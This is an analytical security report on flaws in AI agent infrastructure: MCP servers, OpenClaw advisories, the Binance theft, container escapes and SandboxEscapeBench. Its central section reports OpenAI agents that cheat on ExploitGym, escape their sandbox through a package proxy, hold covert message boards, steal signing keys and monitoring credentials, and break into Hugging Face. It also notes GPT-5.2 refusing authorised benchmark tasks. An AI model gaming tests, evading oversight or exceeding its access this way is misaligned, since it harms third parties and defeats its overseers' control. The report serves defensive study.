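### What one agent's advisories contain

The advisories above each concern one kit or server, so we can learn little from them about how common weak caller checks are in agent software as a whole. The best count comes from Zhang and colleagues, who examined the security advisories for one local agent, OpenClaw. People install OpenClaw on their own machines, where it can use the shell, browser, stored credentials and messaging accounts. Its maintainers published 602 advisories between January 31 and May 15, 2026, or nearly six a day. The researchers kept the 446 for which they could recover the faulty source code in a form their tools could scan.

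Of these, 12 were critical in severity, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. The largest class was authorisation bypass, with 77 advisories. Path traversal, where a program reads or writes outside its permitted folder, had 31, command injection 30 and server-side request forgery 20. Missing authentication, the class that best fits a server that accepts every local caller, had 10.

These figures suggest that OpenClaw asked for identification more often than it checked permissions correctly. But the study doesn't count loopback trust separately, and some of the 77 authorisation failures may have involved it. An agent with only ten advisories isn't necessarily safer, because a large number can also mean that many people are looking for flaws and that the maintainers publish them.

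The study mainly aimed to find out whether automatic scanners could catch such flaws. Standard scanners search source code for patterns typical of web applications. The researchers wrote additional rules for two of them, Semgrep and CodeQL, using the 229 advisories published before April 2026, then tested the rules once on the 217 that came later.

| Scanner | Later advisories caught with standard rules | With the added agent rules |
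|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The improvement looks large, and the researchers tested on advisories they hadn't seen when they wrote the rules. But the scoring was generous, because a scanner got credit for an advisory if it raised any warning, even an unrelated one, in any file that the repair had changed. The code samples contained only those files, so a rule that raises many warnings will score well partly by luck.

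On OpenClaw's full source code as of June 2026, the new rules produced 3,473 warnings with Semgrep and 3,756 with CodeQL. One reviewer checked 50 of them and judged that six matched the fault the rule described, a precision of 12%. Two of the six were an authentication function that let callers through by default and a sandbox setting that was off by default. Both are the same kind of fault as those in the MCP kits, where the safe option existed or was easy to add but the software started without it.

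The rules were weakest on incomplete blocklists, catching 38% to 50% of them, depending on the scanner. The researchers explain that the faulty code looks exactly like correct code because the fault is a missing entry. Pydantic AI's maintainers had the same difficulty with their blocklist of metadata addresses.

Zhang and colleagues expect their categories to carry over to other local agents, which is plausible because every such agent has to load tools, run commands and control who can call it. But they tested only OpenClaw, and their data leaves out flaws that nobody has reported. The study is good evidence that one popular agent had many failures in checking callers, but it doesn't show how common such failures are in other agents.

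### Grafana's session identifiers

A server can also appear to check its callers when it doesn't. Grafana is a widely used program that gathers logs and performance measurements from a company's systems into dashboards. Its MCP server lets agents query that data through a service account, an identity the operator sets up for the server rather than for a particular person. In *Valid, But Never Issued*, Fogel (2026) reports what the security firm Pillar Security found when it tested who could use that account.

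MCP servers that use HTTP often give each client a session identifier so they can tell which requests belong to the same conversation. Grafana's server required an identifier but checked only its format, so a caller could make one up and the server would list its tools and run them. In Pillar's test environment, the server used its own service account to contact Grafana for a caller who had presented no credential.

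This is another confused deputy problem, but Tymshare's operating system could at least identify the user who had run the compiler. Grafana's server couldn't identify its callers, although the session check made it look as though it could. Pillar had earlier found a similar fault in a server for the Dolt database.

Grafana replied that it had shipped the server without authentication and considered adding it a security improvement rather than a vulnerability fix. This is fair in a narrow sense, since there was no authentication to bypass, but an operator who saw the server reject requests without a session identifier could reasonably have assumed that it authenticated callers. Pillar reported the problem on August 2, 2026, and eight days later, on August 10, Grafana released version 1.1.0, which lets operators require a secret token from every caller. The token is optional, so upgrading without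 setting one leaves the server open to anyone who can reach it. The new version sensibly logs an error if an unauthenticated server listens beyond loopback, but it still treats loopback as safe.

Pillar found a separate flaw in one tool, which let the caller choose where the server sent requests. Grafana had already fixed part of this problem. In July, Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header* (2026) had warned that an attacker could make the server send its service-account token to a machine of the attacker's choosing. Version 0.17.1 protected the token, but a second Grafana Labs advisory, in August, reported that this fix hadn't restricted the destinations. Callers could still direct requests to internal services and read the responses. This flaw, CVE-2026-19516, scored 9.1, and version 1.1.0 fixed it.

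The second version of AWS's metadata service relies on attackers rarely being able to choose the kind of request, but Grafana's tool let the caller choose both that and the address. A tool that allows this removes most of the benefit of AWS's redesign. Pillar's researchers tested the flaw against a controlled imitation of the AWS service, where they completed the two-step exchange and received dummy credentials. They did not contact a real metadata service, and Fogel says that not every Grafana MCP server could reach one.

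The published score for CVE-2026-19516 is based on an attacker who already has a low level of access. On a server without a token, everyone who could connect had that access because the server did not authenticate them. The two flaws still needed separate fixes, because authenticating callers does not limit which addresses the server can contact for them. Fogel recommends a list of approved destinations and a second check of the IP address at the moment of connection. The second check guards against DNS rebinding, which works on servers as well as browsers. A hostname can resolve to a harmless address when the server first checks it and to an internal one when the server connects.

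Langflow, a program for building agents, issued genuine identifiers to anyone, whereas Grafana's server accepted identifiers it had never issued. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes an automatic login feature in Langflow, on by default, that gave a caller with no account a full administrator session. IBM disclosed the flaw in October 2026 with a score of 9.8. Earlier fixes had made the credentials expire sooner but left automatic login in place. The feature presumably existed because automatic login makes sense for a program that one person runs on one laptop.

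### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's own AI tools played a part. If this was a case of misplaced internal trust in an AI tool, its size would make it the most important example.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on October 30, said the attacker may have used an engineer's compromised laptop to get into a service container and submit unauthorised withdrawals. A fuller report followed on November 3. According to Constantin's (2026) account of it, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, the intrusion began in June, when an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached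 another engineer with a fake job offer, and after several interviews had him download a coding test that contained malware.

On October 20, the attackers used the AI tool and the second engineer's computer to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals.

Press accounts of the report don't show what the AI tool trusted, what it was for, whose permissions it used, or whether it checked the requests it received. It may have accepted instructions simply because they came from an employee's laptop, in which case it belongs with the local servers above. Or the attackers may have used the engineer's own valid login, and the tool may have identified his account correctly but had far too much access to other people's machines. These two problems would need different fixes.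 The accounts also contain no sign that the attackers hijacked a model through text it read, although people may assume so because an AI tool was involved.

Security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. That seems right, based on the published sequence of events. Fake recruiters and tampered downloads are old methods, and each gave the attackers access to a machine that other systems already trusted. According to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026), Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. Those measures make sense however the tool failed, so they don't show how it failed either.

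## A shared package service that became a way out

Little is public about what Binance's AI tool trusted, but OpenAI and Hugging Face have revealed far more about the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Their sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet but could reach a package proxy that did. Agents in earlier training runs had already been misusing that proxy for about two months.

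OpenAI's August technical report gives the most detail about events inside its own systems. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the break-in from the victim's side. Both companies have reasons to describe their own failures favorably, but their accounts agree on most of the sequence of events.

### Why the sandboxes had a package proxy

OpenAI trains and tests agents in a research environment where each run gets its own container. Many tasks involve installing software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package proxy made by JFrog, to fetch these packages for the containers. Letting every container contact the public package registries would have given every agent a route to the internet. OpenAI wanted the proxy to reduce direct outside access and make installation more reliable.

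The design is sensible, but the containers could reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet. The agents' isolation therefore depended on Artifactory doing nothing for them except fetching packages.

Many of the containers also used the same Artifactory credential, by design. OpenAI's report explains that agents needed a credential to install packages, but not why they had to share one. The likely reason is convenience, since one credential is easier to supply to large numbers of short-lived containers, and there seems little point in distinguishing users who all need the same public software. But with a shared credential, Artifactory couldn't give an agent in a hacking test fewer permissions than an agent filling in a spreadsheet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Artifactory also doesn't keep its users' activity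 separate, so agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another could see traces of what the others had fetched.

Agents could also store files in Artifactory. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) refers to an upload credential "left behind", which suggests that nobody deliberately gave agents that permission.

### From notes to an administrator account

Agents had written at least one file to Artifactory by April 20. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it couldn't open. It tried and failed to get Artifactory to fetch them, but left a file in the service. On May 12, an agent that lacked a protein database left a note asking others to upload it. More agents began finding such notes on May 13 and added their own requests, using the package store as a message board.

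The agents could do this without exploiting a flaw because their shared credential let them store files. OpenAI had relied on them to use the credential only for packages.

On May 26, agents first got Artifactory to relay requests to outside hosts. This was server-side request forgery, and the package proxy played the same role as Capital One's firewall. Such forgery is especially hard to rule out in a package proxy because its purpose is to fetch what callers request. OpenAI classifies the weakness as a vulnerability and says that agents relied partly on information from the message board to exploit it.

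The same day, agents in an unrelated experiment also reached Hugging Face, through a web cache that OpenAI had provided for limited browsing. They found credentials that six Hugging Face users, or possibly fewer with several credentials each, had exposed publicly, and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack.

A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity around that time, including an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes this as one of several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

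On June 12, Artifactory relayed the agent's request to its own loopback interface and passed back the reply, which contained details of the software version. The information was nearly harmless, and OpenAI's report doesn't connect it with any later step. But the agent was in another container and shouldn't have been able to reach that interface.

Agents in an ExploitGym run turned their ordinary access to Artifactory into administrator access on June 26. They exploited a flaw, unknown to JFrog, in an old function for renewing credentials. Artifactory failed to reject a forged claim about the caller's permissions. The agents needed a valid credential to begin the renewal, and OpenAI had given them the shared one. They created administrator accounts, and by June 29 they were running their own code inside the service.

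On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Scanning is normal in a hacking test, which may be why they weren't more worried, but these agents were scanning OpenAI's own infrastructure instead of their assigned targets.

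As the run continued, the volume of agent activity caused an Artifactory outage late on July 4. While investigating it, responders found the unauthorised accounts and code. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog the next day.

### Two days after the rebuild

A rebuilt Artifactory came online early on July 6. OpenAI had stopped giving new containers the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions, and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service failed. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again and opened a public bug tracker. OpenAI attributes the escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

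The message board returned the same day. OpenAI had removed a credential that too many agents shared, but agents could still create folders without it, and they now put their messages in the folder names. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that the interface the agents used required no authentication.

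METR estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the main board between July 8 and July 13. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and by the afternoon of July 11 these made up most of the agents active on the board. The true totals could be higher, because the agents also communicated in places that METR's data didn't fully cover.

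A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the intrusion, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model played a smaller part. On July 9, two agents running the research model separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. One then tried to contact the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent got out through Artifactory instead. The controls had to allow traffic to this package proxy, and the agent could make the proxy forward its requests further.

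Agents also attacked the proxy's cache that day. Artifactory stores container images, the templates from which containers start, and systems request them by name. Agents used another unknown flaw to make Artifactory store an image they controlled under the name of a trusted one. A machine that later requested the trusted image could have received and run the agents' version, since it would have had only the name to identify the image. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any system had downloaded or run the image.

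The agents needed a base outside OpenAI, so they took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without requiring authentication. Modal's own platform was not compromised. For storage, they used someone's account on another service after the account's credentials had leaked in a public archive. On July 10, an agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access to the platform, and posted them to the message board for others to use.

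### Inside Hugging Face

On Hugging Face's servers, programs called workers automatically process datasets that users upload. The agents first tried to get a worker to contact the cloud metadata service for them. According to the security company Elastic, a list of permitted web addresses blocked the attempt. OWASP recommends this defence against forged requests. But the list applied only to remote addresses, and a worker also had secrets on its own machine.

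Early on July 11, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made a worker read its local files and return their contents, including production credentials. They did this without running any code on the worker. About eleven and a half hours later, they used a second flaw in the processing software to run commands there, and they eventually ran code on 41 workers.

Once the agents could run code on a worker, they could query the metadata service directly and get the machine's credentials. Those credentials carried fairly narrow cloud permissions. Anzenna, a security vendor, reports that the agent could use them to map the environment, but that the cloud provider denied every attempt to change anything. OpenAI's report likewise describes one GPT-5.6 agent that could read information about its own machine but couldn't list the wider system or read its secrets.

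The same machine identity was much more useful inside Hugging Face's clusters. A cluster is a group of machines that run containers under common management, here by software called Kubernetes. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) explains that the cluster recognised the machine and, on request, gave it a storage component's credentials, which carried permission to create containers anywhere in the cluster. The agents used this permission to start a container with access to the machine it ran on, took full control of that machine and spread to eleven machines in all.

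They also read the cluster's stored secrets, including a credential for a connector that several clusters shared. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the connector's account had full administrator rights because of a setup mistake. Hugging Face says the credential made the agent an administrator on two clusters within one second. OpenAI describes a slightly smaller result, administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a powerful new container in another. In both accounts, one stored credential gave access to more than one cluster, much as the shared Artifactory credential had worked for more than one experiment.

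OpenAI puts the time from running code on a single worker to having administrative and machine-level access across several clusters at under 13 hours.

Another stored secret was a signing key, which Hugging Face used to mark identity tokens as genuine. With a copy of the key, the agents could forge tokens that services relying on it accepted. On July 12 they used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file related to their test. trackr.live considers the theft of the key the most serious step, because a stolen signing key, unlike a stolen token, doesn't expire, and its owner has no record of the tokens an intruder makes with it.

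The agents also found a key to Hugging Face's private network and used it to enrol the Modal customer's sandbox, which ran on another company's servers. Hugging Face had protected its source code partly by limiting where requests could come from. Once enrolled, the sandbox counted as an internal machine and could get past those limits. By noze's account, it could reach 181 devices.

On July 13, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and proposed a change to one of them, which triggered an automated build. Hugging Face's build system checked what it was about to execute and didn't let the agents alter its build scripts, even though the proposal came from an account with write permission. Nobody merged the change or released anything from it.

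### What Hugging Face lost and repaired

In a summary quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13. The count covers the whole campaign, including the work on the Modal customer's sandbox. According to trackr.live, the agents spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. Activity peaked on July 11, with 7,677 actions.

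The loss of customer data was small for an intrusion this deep. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest they were related to the test and its solutions. The agents had also read an internal database and some records of search queries. The company found no tampering with its public models, datasets or software packages. The agents' goal probably limited the damage more than Hugging Face's defences did, since the agents had administrator access to several clusters and could have taken or destroyed much more.

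Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, lists the first repairs. The company closed both flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the credentials that the agents had touched. It also tightened the rules about which containers its clusters will start, to address the step that gave agents control of whole machines. Later it blocked containers across the cluster from reaching the metadata service, so an intruder who finds another way to run code on a worker won't automatically get the machine's credentials.

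A replaced signing key can stay usable for longer than a replaced password. trackr.live points out that services often cache the information they use to check tokens, so a forged token may still work until each service drops the old key or the token expires. The July 16 list also doesn't mention moving signing keys out of the clusters' ordinary secret store. If a new key is stored there too, another cluster administrator could read it just as easily.

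Hugging Face's monitoring detected the attack while it was happening. A language model that sorts security alerts connected the signals, but the system didn't raise their priority enough to call anyone in. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### OpenAI's own cluster

On July 13, during the attack on Hugging Face, agents took over Artifactory a second time. They exploited a flaw in how it processed one kind of software package, ran code inside the service and copied the key it used to sign administrator tokens. Artifactory then accepted a token the agents had made.

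OpenAI didn't discover this for six days. In the meantime, the stolen key material and code for making tokens stayed in parts of Artifactory's cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model in a separate test found them. The key was still valid, so these agents could use it to make themselves administrators, and they got in without needing a new flaw in Artifactory.

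The agents also escaped from one of Artifactory's containers to the machine running it, this time through a recently published Linux kernel flaw that OpenAI hadn't yet patched there. According to Willison's summary of the Black Hat talk, they obtained machine credentials from the metadata service, as they had at Hugging Face, and used cluster accounts that had too many permissions. They became cluster administrators, gained access to the service where OpenAI kept its secrets, and read 956 of them, including credentials for sensors used by OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also set up public entry points that may have exposed part of the internal research system to the internet.

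The first alert, at 12:03 UTC, was for unusual activity by Artifactory's cloud identities. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. Agents read the secrets and took control of the underlying machine during those five and a half hours, so even a fairly quick human response was too slow to prevent the most serious breaches. The next day, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

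OpenAI still didn't know that it had attacked Hugging Face. On July 17, after reading about the intrusion, it had contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, in which it had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

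### Granted permissions and unknown flaws

Commentators have disagreed about whether the lesson is about the agents' skill at finding flaws or the access both companies had already granted. The answer is different for each company.

At Hugging Face, the agents needed two flaws to get in and then relied mostly on valid credentials and existing permissions. The metadata service, the cluster and the connector all operated within their settings. trackr.live argues that this was still privilege escalation, since an account with too many permissions is a defect even if nobody breaks any software to use it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly concludes that once the agents could run code, they got further mainly by using exposed service credentials.

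OpenAI's side of the incident depended much more on flaws. The message board in May needed only the agents' existing permissions, but the relayed requests, the administrator access in June, the escape in July, the false container image and the second takeover all exploited weaknesses in Artifactory. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) points out that JFrog's release notes for the repaired version list eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff, though not all of them necessarily played a part in the incident. The kernel flaw used on July 19 belongs in neither group, because it was public and a patch might have prevented its use.

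JFrog concludes that the speed of repairs is now the leading factor in security, and says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Fast repairs help, but they wouldn't have been enough here. OpenAI blocked the June flaw within about a day of discovering the takeover, and the agents got out again through a different flaw that had no patch.

Horatau (2026) makes the more convincing diagnosis in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. He calls the sandbox a classic failure of isolation, because every supposedly separate agent could reach one shared component, Artifactory, that was connected to the network. Any serious flaw in Artifactory was therefore potentially a way out for every agent. OpenAI seems to have accepted much of this criticism, since it removed Artifactory from the research environment.

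Horatau's title goes too far, though. Many organisations run a shared proxy with a few undiscovered flaws and are never harmed by them, because hardly anyone spends months looking for them. JFrog says the full chain of events took 3 million GPU hours, and agents passed on much of what they learned to later agents through the proxy. The design was weak before any agent used it, but exposing the extent of its flaws took an unusual amount of searching.

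## Containers and the interfaces that control them

A container runs on the same kernel as its host. The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles memory, files and devices for every program on the machine. Because the kernel is shared, OpenAI's agents could leave an Artifactory container on July 19 through a flaw in the Linux kernel. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* that the flaw is now on a US government list of exploited flaws.

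A container gives a program its own view of the machine it runs on. The program sees its own files, list of running programs and usually its own network, and it normally can't see the host's. The host and all its containers share one kernel, which maintains these separate views, so a program that gains control of the kernel can bypass all of them.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides the real hardware among the virtual machines, so an agent that takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Virtual machines usually use more memory and take longer to start than containers. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that much open-source agent software uses ordinary Docker containers for performance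 and compatibility. They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which does not consider a standard container a strong boundary on its own and recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with containers inside it.

Docker is a widely used program for building and running containers. Its engine receives commands through a control interface and uses a smaller program called runc to create each container. An agent might escape a container because it can reach the control interface, because someone started the container with permissions that defeat its isolation, or because runc or the kernel has a flaw. The first two are configuration mistakes that administrators can prevent, but a flaw remains until someone finds and patches it. *A Systematic Mapping Study* (2025) makes a similar distinction, listing a misconfigured Docker interface under configuration and kernel exploits under the host.

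### Control interfaces within reach

Whoever controls Docker's engine effectively controls the host, because the engine can start a container with access to any of the host's files. The engine's interface normally accepts commands from any program that can reach it. People sometimes deliberately expose this interface inside a container, for instance so that a build tool can start other containers, and a coding agent may well need to start containers too.

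Careless settings can also expose a container's control interface to the agent inside it. In the local agent OpenClaw, the scaffold used to pass its sandbox settings to Docker without checking them, and one setting could put Docker's control interface inside the agent's sandbox. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) explains that the code treated these settings as the operator's input and did not account for an agent influencing them. The maintainers added a list of host locations that a sandbox may not include. This closes the known route, but it is the same kind of defense that failed in Pydantic AI.

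Docker Desktop, the version of Docker for personal computers, had a flaw that didn't depend on anyone misconfiguring it. Docker's *CVE-2025-9074* (2025) records that Linux containers could reach the engine's control interface over Docker's internal network, and that the interface didn't authenticate them. A container could create new containers and control existing ones. In some circumstances, such as a common setup on Windows, the container could also open the host's drive with the permissions of the person running Docker. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. It was present from version 4.25 until Docker fixed it in version 4.44.3 on August 20, 2025.

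Docker Desktop has a setting that exposes the control interface on localhost, and another, Enhanced Container Isolation, that is meant to confine containers more tightly. Neither made any difference, so users were still exposed with the first off and the second on. The engine trusted its internal network much as the MCP kits trusted loopback, even though the containers it was supposed to confine were on that network.

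Docker has since reported related problems in its security announcements. Version 4.46.0 ignored the configuration that restricts which commands a container may send to the control interface, and an update on September 25, 2025 fixed this. In April 2026, the company fixed two flaws in Docker Model Runner, its tool for running AI models locally, that let code in a container run on the host.

As early as 2024, o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, used a misconfigured Docker interface during a test to start containers and read protected files. The model was working on a capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise in which the solver looks for a hidden string. It scanned the network and found the interface on the machine that hosted the evaluation. OpenAI's system card for o1 documents the case, and Marchand and colleagues summarise it.

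The exercise was a hacking task, so it is hard to say how far o1 departed from what its testers wanted. But o1 used its hacking skills on the test's own infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents did on a far larger scale in 2026. The misconfiguration probably mattered more than the model's ability, since an open control interface takes little skill to use once someone has found it.

### Permissions granted at the start

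Docker lets whoever starts a container loosen its isolation, for example by giving it write access to a host folder. A "privileged" container has hardly any of the usual restrictions. Developers often choose these options because a program fails without them, then forget they are on. The agents at Hugging Face got control of a host by starting a container that had access to the host.

A container's root user, its administrator, can be the host's root user or an ordinary host account that appears as root only inside the container. The maintainers of LXC, an older container system, consider containers that share the host's root user inherently unsafe, and typically don't count an escape from one as a security flaw. Ubuntu's *runC / docker.io privileged container escape (CVE-2019-5736)* (2019) quotes their policy. The history of runc gives the policy some support.

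### Flaws in runc

runc is a small program, but Docker, Podman and several other container systems use it by default. It has to run with high permissions on the host while it handles files from inside the container. This makes it a natural confused deputy.

In 2019 Adam Iwaniuk and Borys Popławski discovered that a root process in a container could change runc's program file on the host, then gain root access to the host and every other container on it. runc's design had, in effect, relied on the container not interfering while runc started or joined it. According to Ubuntu, the fix makes runc copy itself into memory, seal the copy against changes and run from the copy, so an attacker can no longer reach the file on disk. The flaw didn't affect containers whose root user was an ordinary account on the host. *Runc and CVE-2019-5736*, guidance for Kubernetes users, names unvetted container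 images from public repositories as the most common source of risk.

The 2024 flaw, CVE-2024-21626, occurred because runc failed to close some of its references to host files, which could give a process in a new container access to the host's file system. Version 1.1.12 of runc fixed the flaw on January 31, 2024, and Docker Desktop got the fix a day later. According to Docker, Enhanced Container Isolation did reduce the harm this time.

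Three more flaws followed in November 2025. In *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, runc maintainer Aleksa Sarai (2025) says each could lead to a full escape. In all three, a container could substitute one file for another during setup, and runc then used its host permissions on the wrong file. The fix, released in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3, took more than 20 patches and included an audit of every place where runc writes to a file.

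The maintainers already knew that one of these attacks was possible. An earlier fix had checked only that runc was writing to the right general type of file, and they had publicly discussed closing that gap later. They were building a more thorough defence when other researchers reported the flaw. Two other runtimes, crun and youki, had similar bugs, which Sarai calls "very easy-to-make logic flaws".

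Each of the three scored 7.3, though Sarai expects much higher scores for systems such as Docker that accept requests over a network. He says the attacks need a container with a custom arrangement of files, so people who run only trusted images are safe. That assurance is weaker for people who use coding agents, because the instructions for building an image can also specify such an arrangement, and an agent may write those instructions itself or download them with somebody else's project. Running the container without root rights, or mapping its root user to an ordinary account on the host, helps against all three. LXC's maintainers had been recommending something similar.

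### SandboxEscapeBench

In March 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests how well models can escape containers. Marchand and colleagues describe it as a sandbox within a sandbox. The model works in a container inside a virtual machine, and a file on the virtual machine holds a secret string. The model passes if it submits the string, which it should be able to read only by leaving the container. A model that escapes the container is still confined to the virtual machine, away from real systems.

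The researchers gave each of the 18 scenarios a known weakness. Eight concern the container runtime and its settings, six the kernel, and four Kubernetes. An expert rated their difficulty from 1 to 5. The easiest should take an experienced professional less than ten minutes, and the hardest should take one to two hours. The original study gave nine models five attempts at each scenario, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The researchers later added four newer models and raised the limit to 100 million.

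The paper reports success by difficulty. By type of escape, the scenarios divide into two with a reachable control interface, six with excessive permissions and ten with a software flaw. The table averages the published results for ten of the models, weighting each scenario equally.

| Model | Token limit | Control interface | Excessive permissions | Software flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 70% | 23% | 0% |
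| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 60% | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 97% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 97% | 74% |

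The stronger models almost always escaped from misconfigured containers, as GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 already did by late 2025. The models differed much more in how often they escaped through software flaws. The individual rates are rough, because five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. One of the two control-interface scenarios, an account with permission to create containers, could also count as excessive permissions. Neither problem changes the overall pattern.

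GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, which Marchand and colleagues suggest might be a side effect of changes in training. Reluctance may also partly explain the low score. In their transcripts, GPT-5.2 stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures, and in about 46% of its attempts it produced something like a refusal, often asking for proof of authorisation. Its score therefore isn't a good estimate of what the model could do if it were less hesitant.

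### More computation, and broken sandboxes

In the original runs, success rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the token budget. Many attempts cost around $1, so an attacker, or an agent whose spending nobody is watching, can afford to try many times or let one attempt run longer.

The smooth trend is an average over very different weaknesses. Some scenarios seem to need a minimum amount of work before any attempt succeeds, while in others a short attempt can succeed by luck. Marchand and colleagues warn that a model that fails at one budget might not fail at a larger one. This also makes the lower half of the table harder to interpret, because the newer models had forty times the budget and the published averages don't show how much of the gain came from better models and how much from more computation.

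Telling Opus 4.5 which weakness was present roughly doubled its success on hard scenarios. The same information helped GPT-5 improve faster at very small budgets but barely changed its final results.

On the harder scenarios, success levelled off in the 100-million-token runs, largely because the models broke their own sandboxes. An attempted exploit would crash the container or the whole virtual machine, and the model could not continue. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts and in about half of GPT-5.5's. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's access. That is reasonable for an agent with one sandbox, but someone who runs thousands of sandboxes may restart a crashed one automatically.

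### Planted flaws and willing models

Every scenario contains a way out, and the benchmark doesn't measure how many real containers have such weaknesses, so the success rates don't show how likely an agent is to escape from an ordinary container. The test environment also had no monitoring, and the model usually started with root rights inside the container. A well-run company would give an agent fewer of these advantages. But the models used a simple scaffold without web search or lasting memory, so a better-equipped agent might exploit the same weakness more effectively.

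The prompt told the models that they were authorised security researchers in a container and that the goal was to leave it. The results are therefore evidence about ability, and almost no evidence about whether a model would try to escape without being asked. This limitation matters less for a hijacked model, since the attacker can supply the goal, than for a misaligned model, where the main question is whether it would try on its own.

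While the developers were building the benchmark, models found four unintended escape routes. Two used default login credentials left in the virtual machine, and the other two used a different kernel flaw from the one under test. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* mentions one such route as a sign of how easily gaps appear even when security-conscious people design the setup. These models had also been told to escape, but the weaknesses were real oversights. Four oversights in a project of 18 scenarios built by specialists in this subject suggest that other people's containers may have similar gaps.

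### Kernel flaws since March 2026

AISI reported in its summary of the first results that no model had solved the hardest scenarios, although the paper's updated table lists two successes by Opus 4.5 on one of them. Mythos Preview, announced in April, has since solved all 18 scenarios at least once, compared with ten for Opus 4.5. The public version of the benchmark no longer separates the strongest models very well.

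SandboxEscapeBench also uses only old, published flaws, some from 2016 and 2017. The test in *ExploitGym* (2026), which OpenAI's agents later tried to cheat on, has harder kernel tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of them and Mythos Preview solved 12, while no other model solved more than one. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on SandboxEscapeBench, so a ranking from either test is weak evidence of which model is more capable.

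By November, an unreleased OpenAI model had found and exploited 948 distinct flaws in the Linux kernel, each giving it root access. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at about $1,280 per flaw, or $1.2 million in all. Containers block some kernel functions, so many of these flaws might not work from inside one. But a few would be enough, and it no longer seems safe to assume that a fully patched kernel will withstand a model like this.

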